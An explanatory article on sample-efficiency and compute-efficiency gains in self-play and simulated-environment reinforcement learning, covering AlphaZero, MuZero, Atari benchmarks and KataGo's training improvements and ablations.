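# Sample-efficiency gains in self-play and simulated-environment reinforcement learning

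## How self-play and simulators turn compute into training data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by acting in an *environment* and observing what follows. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. In chess the environment is the board with its rules, an action is a move, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it becomes +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Estimating value helps a great deal because the reward may arrive a hundred moves after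 the mistake that decided the game.

Reinforcement learning systems learn from recorded experience. One recorded step, such as a board position and what happened there, is a *sample*. An image classifier gets its samples from photographs that people have taken and labelled, but a reinforcement learning system has to produce its own. When the environment is a computer program, producing samples requires little besides computation (compute, for short). In *self-play*, the system also supplies the opponent, with the current version playing both sides. When Google DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from self-play alone, it gave as a motive that human knowledge can be too expensive or too unreliable to use, and is unavailable for some problems.

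Researchers have since found many ways to reach the same strength from fewer samples. Generating samples takes compute, but whether using fewer of them saves compute depends on what goes into each one. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero and the template for most later systems, is a good first example.

### The AlphaZero loop

Game-playing programs have long paired a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions reached. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades people wrote the evaluation function by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the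 game's result, v. AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method from 2006 that samples continuations instead of trying them all. The network starts with random weights, and the system has no initial knowledge of the game beyond its rules.

Before each move the system runs 800 playouts. A playout starts at the current position and descends the tree of continuations examined so far, taking at each position the move c with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper behind the Go program KataGo, writes the score as

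V(c) + k × P(c) × √n / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average value found so far beneath the move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, n(c) is the number of playouts already sent through it, n is the number sent through all the moves at that position, and k is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. Suppose that 100 playouts have passed through a position, 60 of them through a favourite with P = 0.5 and V = 0.10, and 2 through an outsider with P = 0.1 and V = 0.05. The favourite scores about 0.19 and the outsider about 0.42, so the next playout goes to the outsider. When a playout arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the search averages the resulting value into every move along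 the path.

After 800 playouts, the share of visits to each move forms a new set of move probabilities, π, usually better than the network's own. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network may favour it at first, but the search then finds a dangerous reply, and later playouts go to a safer move. AlphaZero draws its move at random in proportion to the visits, and adds noise at the root so that games explore different lines. It then searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.

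Every position of the finished game becomes a sample with two training targets, π for the policy and z for the value. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in the predicted result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Each update averages this loss over a batch of 4,096 positions, and the updated network plays the next games. The network improves because π is computed from hundreds of evaluations, while p comes from only one. Training the network to reproduce π lets it achieve in one evaluation some of what previously took a whole search, and the next search uses this improved network.

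A 200-move game yields 200 searched policies but, as Wu points out, only one noisy result, so the value estimate has too little data even when the policy has enough.

Systems of this type store finished games in a *replay buffer* and draw training batches from it. Neighbouring positions in a game are similar, so mixing positions from many games makes each batch more varied. Using each position several times also gets more training out of the compute spent searching it. Braun's chess system trains on each position four times on average. A block of 500 updates, each on 2,048 positions, uses 1,024,000 training samples, so it needs 256,000 new positions. Training pauses if self-play has not yet generated them.

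### What one game costs

A playout normally takes one network evaluation. A game of about 200 moves, at 800 playouts a move, takes roughly 160,000 evaluations. Silver and colleagues report 21 million games for their Go run, or about 3.4 trillion evaluations.

Training the network on these games took far less compute than generating them. The run made 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or 2.9 billion presentations. Each presentation takes about as much compute as three evaluations, because working out how to change the weights takes around twice the arithmetic of computing the output. Training therefore took the equivalent of fewer than 9 billion evaluations, about one four-hundredth of the self-play. This estimate is rough because games vary in length and a playout that runs into a finished game needs no evaluation, but the division of hardware also suggests that self-play used far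 more compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64, of a newer generation, to train. Over the 34 hours they report for Go, the 5,000 chips amount to about 19 chip-years. Wu, counting several days of running, puts DeepMind's main Go run at about 41 chip-years.

### Searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a learned model made of three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The third outputs a policy and a value from any hidden state.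 The tree search then runs over hidden states instead of real positions. Training unrolls the model for five steps along a recorded stretch of play and corrects its predicted rewards, values and policies at each step, but it doesn't require hidden states to resemble the board. Each playout calls the model at most once, so a search takes about as much compute as one of AlphaZero's. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It still depends on the real environment for its samples, because only steps actually played are recorded, while the positions imagined during search count as compute.

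### Atari: frames, steps and scores

With a learned model, tree search could be used in environments without usable rules. The standard test is a set of video games for the Atari 2600 console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) added an interface to an emulator of the console so that learning programs could play the games. The agent sees the screen, an image of 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the game's score. The emulator produces 60 images, or *frames*, a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed.

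Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames and hold it in between. Each choice is an *environment step*, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) set a budget of 102,400 steps, or about 114 minutes of play. The Atari 100k benchmark, which covers 26 games, still uses roughly this budget. The 2019 paper selected games on which existing methods made some progress, so the 26 are not a random sample of the Atari catalogue. Units also differ between papers. A results table in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists the same budget as 400K environment steps, which are frames under the definition above.

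Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The *human-normalised score*, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* defines it, is

100% × (agent's score − random play) / (human's score − random play)

where the human is a professional games tester. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human 14.6, so an agent that breaks even at 0 gets 20.7 / 35.3, or 59%. A perfect 21 gets only 118%. In Breakout, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a score for MuZero equal to 2,999%. A few games of the Breakout sort can carry the mean, and for this reason papers give the median as well. The gap can be wide: the Dreamer agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* has a mean of 125% and a median of 49% on Atari 100k.

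The human reference is also modest. "Human level" on this scale means the level of one tester, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that the median human world record on the same scale is about 4,400%. The reference scores date from 2015 and are still used, for instance in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). They work well enough for comparing one agent with another.

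### When fewer samples mean less compute

*Sample efficiency* is how few samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Compute efficiency* is how little total computation it needs to reach that level, including the computation used to generate data. Forecasters often convert compute efficiency into "effective compute", which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference algorithm. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) observe in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that research papers usually measure progress mainly by sample efficiency, and that this amounts to counting the resources used to run the environment while ignoring those used to run the algorithm.

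A simple identity puts both on one bill:

total compute = N × (cost of simulating and choosing an action) + N × R × (cost of an update)

N is the number of samples, and R is the *replay ratio*, the number of training updates per sample. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the updates-to-data ratio. R can be far below one because a single update uses a whole batch of samples. Braun's chess system, for example, makes 500 updates for every 256,000 positions, a ratio of 1 to 512.

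Published compute formulas tend to cover part of this. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) counts only the second term, as ten times the product of network size, batch size, updates per sample and number of samples. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the compute spent on each observation by the number of observations, and notes that planning steps may need to be added for an agent that plans with a model. Hilton and colleagues include the simulator. They express the compute for each simulator step as the size of a network that would take the same compute to run, and add that to the size of the agent's own network. They conclude that using a network that needs much less compute than its environment is usually inefficient.

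Halving N halves the total if nothing else changes, because N multiplies both terms. But methods that save samples usually do so by spending more computation on each one. For example, an agent might collect a million samples, use 50 network evaluations to choose each action, and make one update per sample on a batch of 10 positions, at 3 evaluations per position. The simulator itself uses little enough compute to leave out.

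| Change | Samples | Choosing an action | Updates per sample | One update | Total (millions of evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 80 |
| Half the samples, all else fixed | 500,000 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Half the samples, twice the playouts | 500,000 | 100 | 1 | 30 | 65 |
| Half the samples, a network twice as costly | 500,000 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 80 |
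| Half the samples, four times the updates | 500,000 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 85 |
| Half the samples, each training position searched again | 500,000 | 50 | 1 | 530 | 290 |
| The same samples, half the playouts | 1,000,000 | 25 | 1 | 30 | 55 |

The five agents that use half the samples are twice as sample-efficient as the first, if they reach the same strength. Their compute ranges from half the first agent's to more than three and a half times as much. The one that uses the most compute searches stored positions again to get fresh targets, which is the idea behind MuZero Reanalyse. The last agent saves compute with no gain in sample efficiency. In general, cutting N saves compute only when the compute per sample rises by a smaller factor than N falls.

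How hard that condition is to meet depends on whether generating data or training on it takes more compute. In AlphaZero's Go run, each position took about 800 evaluations to generate and about 2 to train on. Ten times as many updates would have raised the total per position only from roughly 802 to 820, so needing fewer samples would have cut compute almost proportionally. The balance was much closer in MuZero's Atari runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 chips for self-play and 16 for training on each board game, but 32 and 8 on each Atari game. They attribute the difference to using 50 playouts per move in Atari instead of 800, and to a dynamics function that is small compared with the part of the network that processes the screen.

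An agent that doesn't search chooses each action with a single evaluation, so updates can easily account for most of its compute. Rybkin and colleagues measured the tradeoff between samples and compute for such agents, mainly on simulated control tasks. As they raised the number of updates per sample, the data needed to reach a given score fell along a power law towards a floor, while the compute needed rose. Samples and compute are therefore substitutes to some extent for these agents, and an improvement in one can simply come from using more of the other.

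A learned model lets an agent turn compute into training data on a larger scale. The agent in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* trained on about 15 million steps generated by its own model and roughly 100,000 from the real game, but its sample count includes only the real steps. The emulator could have supplied more of these quickly. At the full speed quoted in 2012, it runs two hours of Atari play in a little over a minute.

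A language model that learns from existing text needs no compute for the first term of the identity, because people have already written the text. Its training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) read, so at a fixed model size, needing fewer tokens saves compute in proportion. But the stock of text is finite, and training for longer does not add to it. Each sample from a physical robot takes machine time, causes wear and often requires a person standing by, so a method that halves the samples may be worth having even if it multiplies the compute by ten. Rybkin and colleagues use a budget of the form C + δD, where C is compute, D is the amount of data and δ is the weight given to each additional sample relative to compute. This weight is large for a robot. The first term of the identity already includes the compute a simulator uses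 to produce samples, so adding δD would count those samples twice.

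## KataGo: the changes to AlphaZero's training

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that DeepMind kept game-specific additions and complicated algorithms out of AlphaZero because it wanted to show how far a plain learning system could go. This left room for improvement, though for a while people took it to mean that additions would not help. Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, tried many additions on Go, and most of those described below take little compute. The resulting program, KataGo, starts from random play and learns from no human games. In 2019 it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about one-fiftieth of the compute.

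Some of the changes are easier to understand with the rules of Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. At the end, each player scores one point for every location they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, also gets a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins.

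### The ablation runs

To measure what each change contributed, Wu ran *ablations*, training the system from scratch for about two days per run with one component removed and everything else the same. Networks from these runs and the main run then played about 147,000 games against each other, and Wu computed Elo ratings from the results. A lead of 100 Elo points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Wu paired closely matched networks more often because a game with a predictable result gives little information about strength.

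Networks of different sizes need different amounts of compute per evaluation, so Wu measured all self-play in equivalent evaluations of the largest network, assuming that compute per evaluation is proportional to a network's number of blocks (groups of layers) times the square of its width. After 2.5 billion of these evaluations, the complete system was rated 1,329 Elo, and the run without global pooling, a change to the network, was rated 1,153. The complete system had reached 1,153 with 1.60 times less self-play, and this ratio is the factor for global pooling.

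| Component removed | Elo at 2.5 billion evaluations | Factor | How the component saves compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 | |
| Mixing fast and full searches | 1,242 | 1.37 | Cheaper games, so more results to learn from |
| Forced exploration, with a cleaned policy target | 1,276 | 1.25 | More learning per sample |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 | Better network |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 | More learning per sample |
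| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 | More learning per sample |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 | Better network inputs, slightly shorter games |

In the cost identity, a change that extracts more learning from each sample lowers N, the number of samples. A better network does too, provided that it takes no more compute to evaluate. The factors measure savings in self-play compute. Except for the mixed searches, the saving in samples should be about as large, because the changes don't affect the compute per sample.

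The table rests on one run per component, and runs with identical settings end at slightly different strengths. In GoNN, Wu's repository of earlier experiments on Go networks, two networks trained identically on the same games differed by 2 Elo in matches with 400 playouts per move and by 19 Elo with 100. The smallest drop in the table is 53 Elo, but self-play may well amplify small differences more than training on a fixed set of games does, so the order of neighbouring rows is weak evidence of which component matters more. Wu also suspects that the factors are too low, since several components were still gaining in importance when the two days ended.

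### Fast and full searches

Any fixed number of playouts per move is a compromise between AlphaZero's two training targets. Each game gives the value target only one noisy result, so value learning benefits from playing more games with fewer playouts, even if the play is somewhat weaker. Wu points out that the first version of AlphaGo learned a decent value network from games played without any look-ahead. The policy target needs deep searches, because with few playouts the visit counts stay close to the network's own move probabilities and training on them teaches it little. Another Go programmer's informal tests had put the best number of playouts for policy learning near AlphaZero's 800.

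Wu's answer is *playout cap randomization*, which chooses at random on each turn between a full search and a fast one. A quarter of turns get the full search, which started at 600 playouts in the main run and later rose to 1,000. The rest get the fast search, which started at 100 playouts and rose to 200. Only the positions with a full search go into the training data. On fast turns, KataGo also turns off exploration noise so that it plays as well as it can with so few playouts.

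With a fixed cap of 600, a 200-move game takes 120,000 playouts and yields 200 policy targets and one result. The mixture uses 50 full searches and 150 fast ones, or 45,000 playouts, and yields 50 policy targets and one result. With 120,000 playouts, the mixture therefore produces about 2.7 games, which provide 2.7 times as many independent results for value training but a third fewer policy targets (133 instead of 200).

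The technique reduces the number of playouts per game but raises the number per recorded position from 600 to 900, counting the fast searches around it. Each recorded position is more informative because fewer of them share the same game result. The effect is even clearer in comparison with a fixed cap of 250, which takes about as many playouts per game as the mixture's average of 225 a turn. The mixture records only a quarter as many positions per game, but the network still learns faster.

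Wu tried fixed caps of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600, and the mixture clearly beat all five. The run at 600 had too little data. In an informal trial it overfitted badly to its few games, and Wu had to double the number of recent positions it trained on. Wu did not test AlphaZero's own setting of 800, so the 1.37 figure is a comparison with other sensible choices for KataGo, not with AlphaZero itself. The balance between the two targets also depends on the game, and the mixture did not help in Braun's chess system.

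Noisy game results remain a problem for AlphaZero-style programs. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* lists the high variance of value labels as one reason AlphaZero is inefficient. It proposes branching games at uncertain positions, playing out several variations and combining their results into one label.

### Exploring without learning the exploration

If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search will rarely try it, and its strength may never be discovered. AlphaZero adds noise at the root to try to prevent this, and KataGo does the same, using a mixture of 75% network policy and 25% noise. Wu noticed that this often fails even when the noise lands on a good move. If the first evaluation of the unfamiliar move is poor, the search formula favors other moves, and the good move remains undiscovered.

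KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every root move that has received at least one:

n_forced(c) = √(k × P(c) × n)

Here P(c) is the move's probability after the noise, n is the number of playouts at the root, and k is 2. If the noise has raised a move's probability to 5%, the minimum is about 3 playouts after 100 and about 8 after 600. Because of the square root, the minimum grows more slowly than the search, so a bad move wastes a smaller share of a longer search, falling here from about 3% to a little over 1%.

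Most of the moves that noise promotes are bad. Because the playout counts are also the policy target, AlphaZero would train the network to give these moves some probability, and later searches would use playouts on them even without noise. Forced playouts would make this worse, so Wu's second step, *policy target pruning*, removes them from the counts before the counts become a training target.

The procedure uses AlphaZero's search formula to score the move with the most playouts, the favourite. It then subtracts playouts from each other move, up to the forced number, as long as that move's score stays below the favourite's. In the example, suppose the favourite has a value of 0.10, a probability of 50% and 400 of the 600 playouts, which gives it a score of about 0.13. The forced move has 8 playouts and a value of −0.30. Its score would be 0.04 with 3 playouts and 0.15, above the favourite's,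 with 2. Pruning therefore removes 5 of the 8 playouts and leaves the 3 that the formula would have spent without forcing. If the forced move had a value of 0.20 instead, its score would already exceed the favourite's and it would lose no playouts. KataGo also drops any move left with a single playout.

Networks trained with both steps put less probability on bad moves near the edge of the board. Wu removed the two steps together, so the 1.25 figure measures their combined effect. Wu also argues more generally that the best distribution of playouts for search may not be the best one for training the policy. Without some form of pruning, a search formula that wins more games can still disrupt training, because the policy learns to copy how the formula distributes playouts. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* later took this further by redesigning how AlphaZero picks the moves to search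 at the root, on the ground that some of the original mechanisms perform poorly when playouts are few.

### Seeing the whole board

KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, is mostly a stack of *convolutions*. A convolution computes new numbers for each point on the board from the numbers at that point and its neighbours. In most layers these neighbours are the adjacent points, so information travels one point per layer. KataGo's smallest network has one layer that reaches two points, followed by twelve that reach one. Information can therefore travel at most 14 points through these layers, which is not enough to cross the 18 points between opposite edges of the board.

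Go has tactics that span the board. The best known is *ko*, a position in which two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The rules forbid immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back first plays a threat somewhere else, then recaptures if the opponent answers it. Whether a player can win the fight in one corner may therefore depend on the threats available in the opposite corner. The score also affects local choices, since a player who is ahead should simplify the position and a player who is behind should complicate it.

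*Global pooling* carries information from the whole board directly to every point. At two or three places in its stack of layers, the network takes some of its *channels* (each channel holds one number for every point) and computes three summaries of each: the average over the board, that average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. A further layer turns these summaries into one adjustment for each remaining channel, and the network adds that adjustment at every point. The part of the network that outputs the policy has a similar structure.

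The idea came from GoNN, Wu's experiments in training networks to predict human moves. Wu displayed 16 of the channels that fed the summaries, and most had a recognisable meaning. One responded to any ko fight of some value, several to the stage of the game or the urgency of local fights, and two to the areas each player controlled. After a capture in a ko, the network began to predict threats on the far side of the board that it would not otherwise have predicted.

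A separate test in the same repository isolates the gain in learning. Wu trained one network with pooling and two without on the same 140 million positions from other programs' games. The network with pooling was 77 to 79 Elo stronger than the others at 400 playouts per move, and 53 to 72 Elo stronger at 100. It ran at almost the same speed, since the pooled channels replaced ordinary ones and computing an average takes little work. The gain in learning is therefore also a gain in compute efficiency.

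Removing pooling from self-play lowered playing strength by 176 Elo. The two tests used different opponents and search depths, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a larger effect in self-play would not be surprising, because a better network also plays better games for its successor to learn from. In the ablation, pooling, policy target pruning and predicting the opponent's reply all made little difference early in the run and more as it progressed.

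### Predicting the opponent's reply

The next change adds one output to the network. Besides the move probabilities for the player to move, the network predicts the policy target of the following turn, when the opponent will be choosing. The loss gains the term

−0.15 × Σ π_opp(m) log p_opp(m)

where m runs over the moves, π_opp is the target from the opponent's search and p_opp is the prediction. KataGo never uses this prediction in play. Its only purpose is to shape what the network learns about the position, which is why Wu gave it a small weight.

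Training the network to predict the opponent's reply requires no extra search, because self-play has to choose that move anyway. To predict the reply, the network has to represent some of what each side is threatening, which also helps it choose the current move. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had already found that such targets made Darkforest, Facebook's earlier Go program, better at predicting human moves. Wu applied the idea to self-play and measured an efficiency gain of a factor of 1.30, which is large for one extra output. Wu suggests that agents without an opponent could predict their own later actions, or the environment's response, for the same purpose.

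### Ownership, score and the problem of credit

The biggest factor, 1.65, comes from breaking the result of the game into its parts. In Go the result is a function of quantities that anyone can read off the final board. Black wins if

(Black's points) − (White's points) − komi > 0

and each player's points are a sum over the locations on the board. AlphaZero keeps only the sign of this sum. A loss by half a point and a loss by sixty produce the same label.

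Suppose that early in a game the network gives Black an 80% chance of winning. It evaluates three of the corners correctly, but in the fourth it wrongly rates a group of Black stones as safe. White later kills the group and wins by ten points. The value target for the early position records a loss, which shows that the 80% was too high but not where the mistake was. Training therefore adjusts everything that contributed to the 80%, including the correct evaluations of the other three corners. These wrong adjustments average out only over many games, in which similar corners appear with different surroundings. The problem of working out which part of a decision caused a result is known as *credit assignment*.

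KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each location at the end of the game, which gives 361 additional labels on a full board. In the example, perhaps 25 of these labels, in and around the dead group, contradict the network's prediction. The error, and therefore the correction, is now concentrated in the fourth corner. Wu argues that the network should therefore need fewer samples to learn what it misjudged in such a game.

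The network also predicts the final score, as a probability for each possible margin, and two loss terms train this prediction. The first rewards only the probability placed on the exact margin, so a guess that is two points off does no better than one that is forty off. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so the guess that is forty points off incurs twenty times the penalty of the one that is two off. Wu mostly guessed the weights of the new terms, aiming to give them between a tenth and two fifths of the main terms' influence on training, and lacked the resources to tune them.

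The benefit persisted to the end of the ablation runs, at about the level of a human professional, although one might expect it to fade once the network has learned to judge territory. Wu draws a general rule from this: predicting separate events is likely to help in predicting an outcome that is their sum, depends on all or any of them happening, or correlates strongly with them. The mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Go, but the evidence for the general rule comes from only one game, and that game's result is an exact sum over the board.

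Ownership labels also require a finished board. AlphaZero saved compute by resigning lost games, which ended them before ownership was settled. KataGo plays every game out but searches less once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns. From then on, as that chance approaches zero, KataGo reduces the search towards the fast setting and lowers the probability of recording a position to as little as one in ten. Wu reports that this takes only slightly more compute than resigning. It also removes the need to monitor how often the program resigns games it could have won.

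### Knowledge of Go as an input

AlphaZero's network takes as input the stones, the recent moves and little else. KataGo's also takes facts that an ordinary program can compute from the board, including which groups have one, two or three liberties, which areas are safe even if their owner passes every turn, and which stones are caught in a *ladder*. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens capture on every move and the other has only one way to escape each time. It can run diagonally across the whole board, and a single distant stone in its path may reverse the outcome.

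Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, explained in *A new run of KataGo released* that the network receives ladder information as an input but still has to learn to use it. His experiments in GoNN show why supplying this information made sense. A small network trained only to recognise ladders could do so up to a length of about ten points. When it was also trained to predict human moves, it handled short captures well but long ladders badly, unless Wu weighted the ladder task so heavily that move prediction suffered. Providing the answer as an input worked better than either kind of training.

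This result also limits the case for predicting components. Ladders can decide games, yet adding them as a training target barely improved move prediction. The network can learn ownership fairly easily from the position, but a long ladder requires step-by-step calculation, which its layers are badly suited to. A component probably has to be easier to learn than the whole before predicting it helps training. However, the experiment used human games, in which strong players rarely start ladders that fail, and Wu expected better results from self-play.

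The ablation removed all the special inputs together with two shortcuts for finishing games. After a certain number of passes, KataGo forbids moves inside provably safe territory, and it slightly favours passing when further moves would leave the score unchanged. The 1.55 figure measures the combined effect of the inputs and both shortcuts. This part of KataGo's gain is the least transferable to other domains, because someone has to know which facts are worth computing.

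### Starting with a small network

One large change, which has no ablation factor, was to start KataGo with a small network and replace it with larger ones as training progressed. Wu trained the next size alongside the current one, on the same games, and switched when the larger network's average loss caught up.

| Blocks × channels | Cost of one evaluation, relative to the last | In use until day | Samples generated by then | Elo (ELF OpenGo is near 0) |
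|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 4% | 0.75 | 23 million | −1,276 |
| 10 × 128 | 13% | 1.75 | 55 million | −850 |
| 15 × 192 | 42% | 7.5 | 140 million | −329 |
| 20 × 256 | 100% | 19 | 241 million | +76 |

Starting with a small network reduces the compute needed for each sample. While the program is weak, the network that generates its games needs only a twenty-fourth of the compute that the final network does. Wu estimates that the 10-block network, which was used for a single day, played at the level of a strong professional.

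Based on the table, the run used roughly 60% to 65% of the compute that the same samples would have taken with the largest network throughout. This estimate weights each stage's samples by the compute per evaluation and allows for the deeper searches after the second day. The saving would be a factor of about 1.6, similar to that from global pooling. But a large network may learn more from each early game, and so might have needed fewer games. Only an ablation could settle this, and the two-day runs ended before the largest network came into use.

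The small networks could still improve when Wu replaced them. In KataGo's next major run, the 10-block network was rated −280 Elo when it stopped generating self-play games. After further training on games played by its larger successors, it reached 300, according to the KataGo project's published ratings. That was nearly the strength of the previous run's 15-block network, with less than a third of the computation per evaluation.

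### What later runs gained

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that the 2019 run described above surpassed the result of a seven-day run from February of that year in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware, after major bug fixes and minor optimizations. Halving the time was a larger gain than any single technique in the ablation table provided. Comparisons between whole systems therefore also measure how well their developers debugged and tuned them.

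A third run started in December 2019. The KataGo project estimates that it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the earlier run. The project has published ratings for both runs from the same pool of test games, and each network's file name includes the number of samples its run had generated when the network was produced.

| Day of self-play | 2019 run: samples | 2019 run: Elo | Next run: samples | Next run: Elo |
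|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23 million | −1,146 | 27 million | −1,184 |
| 1.75 | 55 million | −476 | 67 million | −280 |
| 7.5 | 140 million | 327 | 150 million | 512 |
| 15.5 | | | 222 million | 959 |
| 19 | 242 million | 908 | | |

The new run overtook the old one's final strength after 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. Interpolating between the rows gives about 190 to 210 million samples generated by then, so it needed 14% to 21% fewer samples and 26% to 37% less time. The saving in time is larger because the network grows during the run, so the last samples, which the new run avoided, take the most compute to generate.

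One likely source of the gain is training on each position more times. The file names also record how many positions each network trained on, counting repeats. By these counts, summed over the networks, the 2019 run trained on each position about 4 times, and the next run had done so about 7 times by day 15.5. AlphaZero's Go run used each position less than once on average. The extra training adds little compute, because training on a position seven times takes about as much as 21 evaluations, while generating a recorded position takes roughly 900 to 1,600 playouts. Nobody has published an ablation of this change, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

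For other changes, the effect on training is described only in words, if at all. Jane Street reports a mild improvement from training more often on positions where the policy's prediction was far from the search result. One adjustment to the search formula gains perhaps 100 Elo, but only at around 20,000 visits per move, according to the release notes gathered under KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*. It starts to matter at about 3,000 playouts, well above the number used in KataGo's training searches, so it strengthens play without reducing the compute needed for training.

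Since late 2020, volunteers have generated KataGo's training games, more than 106 million so far, and the main advances have come from new network designs. A design released in January 2023 roughly matched the strength of the project's 60-block networks. The project reports that it ran faster on many machines, sometimes as fast as a 40-block network. In July 2026 the project released its first transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all previous networks, but it has not published a figure for how much more efficiently they train. Its main strength graph compares networks at equal numbers of visits, which favours large, slow ones, and the project suggests a correction of 150 to 250 Elo for each doubling of speed.

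## KataGo's fifty-fold saving: how it was measured and what it consists of

KataGo's 2019 run used about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 V100s, and Wu counts 13 to 14 days of its run, which comes to about 74 GPU-years. The ratio is 53, which Wu rounds to 50. Both projects used the same chip, so the comparison needs no hardware conversion.

The saving is measured at a fixed level of strength, that of ELF's final network. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that an earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and that the final network is about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype. To check that KataGo had reached this level, Wu ran three matches of 400 games on a single GPU.

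| Terms of the match | KataGo's wins | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts a move for each side | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds a move for each side | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds a move, with ELF evaluating larger batches | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

KataGo finished slightly ahead, so it probably matched ELF a little before day 19, and the factor at equal strength would be somewhat higher than 53. The choice of where to stop ELF's run has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. ELF trained for 16 days and 1.5 million updates, and Tian and colleagues took their final network from update 1.29 million. They thought, based on win rates during training, that half as many updates at each learning rate could have given similar performance. A run of that length would have taken about 44 GPU-years and reduced KataGo's advantage to a factor of about 31. Nobody has done that run, but ELF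 was a replication of a published method, and its developers had little reason to minimise its compute.

### Counting evaluations instead of GPU-days

A total in GPU-years also depends on how well the software keeps the GPUs busy, so Wu also compared the programs by the measure from the ablation runs, which weights self-play evaluations by the formula blocks × channels² for the network's size. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later measured the operations directly and found 16.8 billion for the largest of the 2019 networks and 0.7 billion for the smallest. The ratio is 24, as the formula predicts, and the formula is accurate to within about 1% for the two sizes in between.

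The number of evaluations is less certain than the weights. KataGo's count is exact, but Wu estimated ELF's by multiplying the average length of a sample of its published games by 1,600 playouts a move, then subtracting 20% because a search sometimes reaches the same position by two routes and can reuse the earlier evaluation. Wu also counted all of KataGo's evaluations as if they were on a full-sized board, although at least half of its games used smaller ones, which overstates KataGo's computation. The factor is again about 50. Since the two measures agree, faster software probably explains little of the difference.

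Wu's other comparison is with Leela Zero, a replication of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained over several years. The saving here is about tenfold, an estimate Wu calls highly approximate. Some of Leela Zero's data was no longer online, so Wu interpolated. Two choices make Leela Zero look more efficient than it was. It trained on some games played by ELF's stronger networks, and Wu did not count the compute behind them. The ratings also compare programs at equal numbers of playouts, although Leela Zero's final 40-block networks took twice as much compute per playout. However, bugs slowed the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run, which inflates KataGo's advantage at low strengths.

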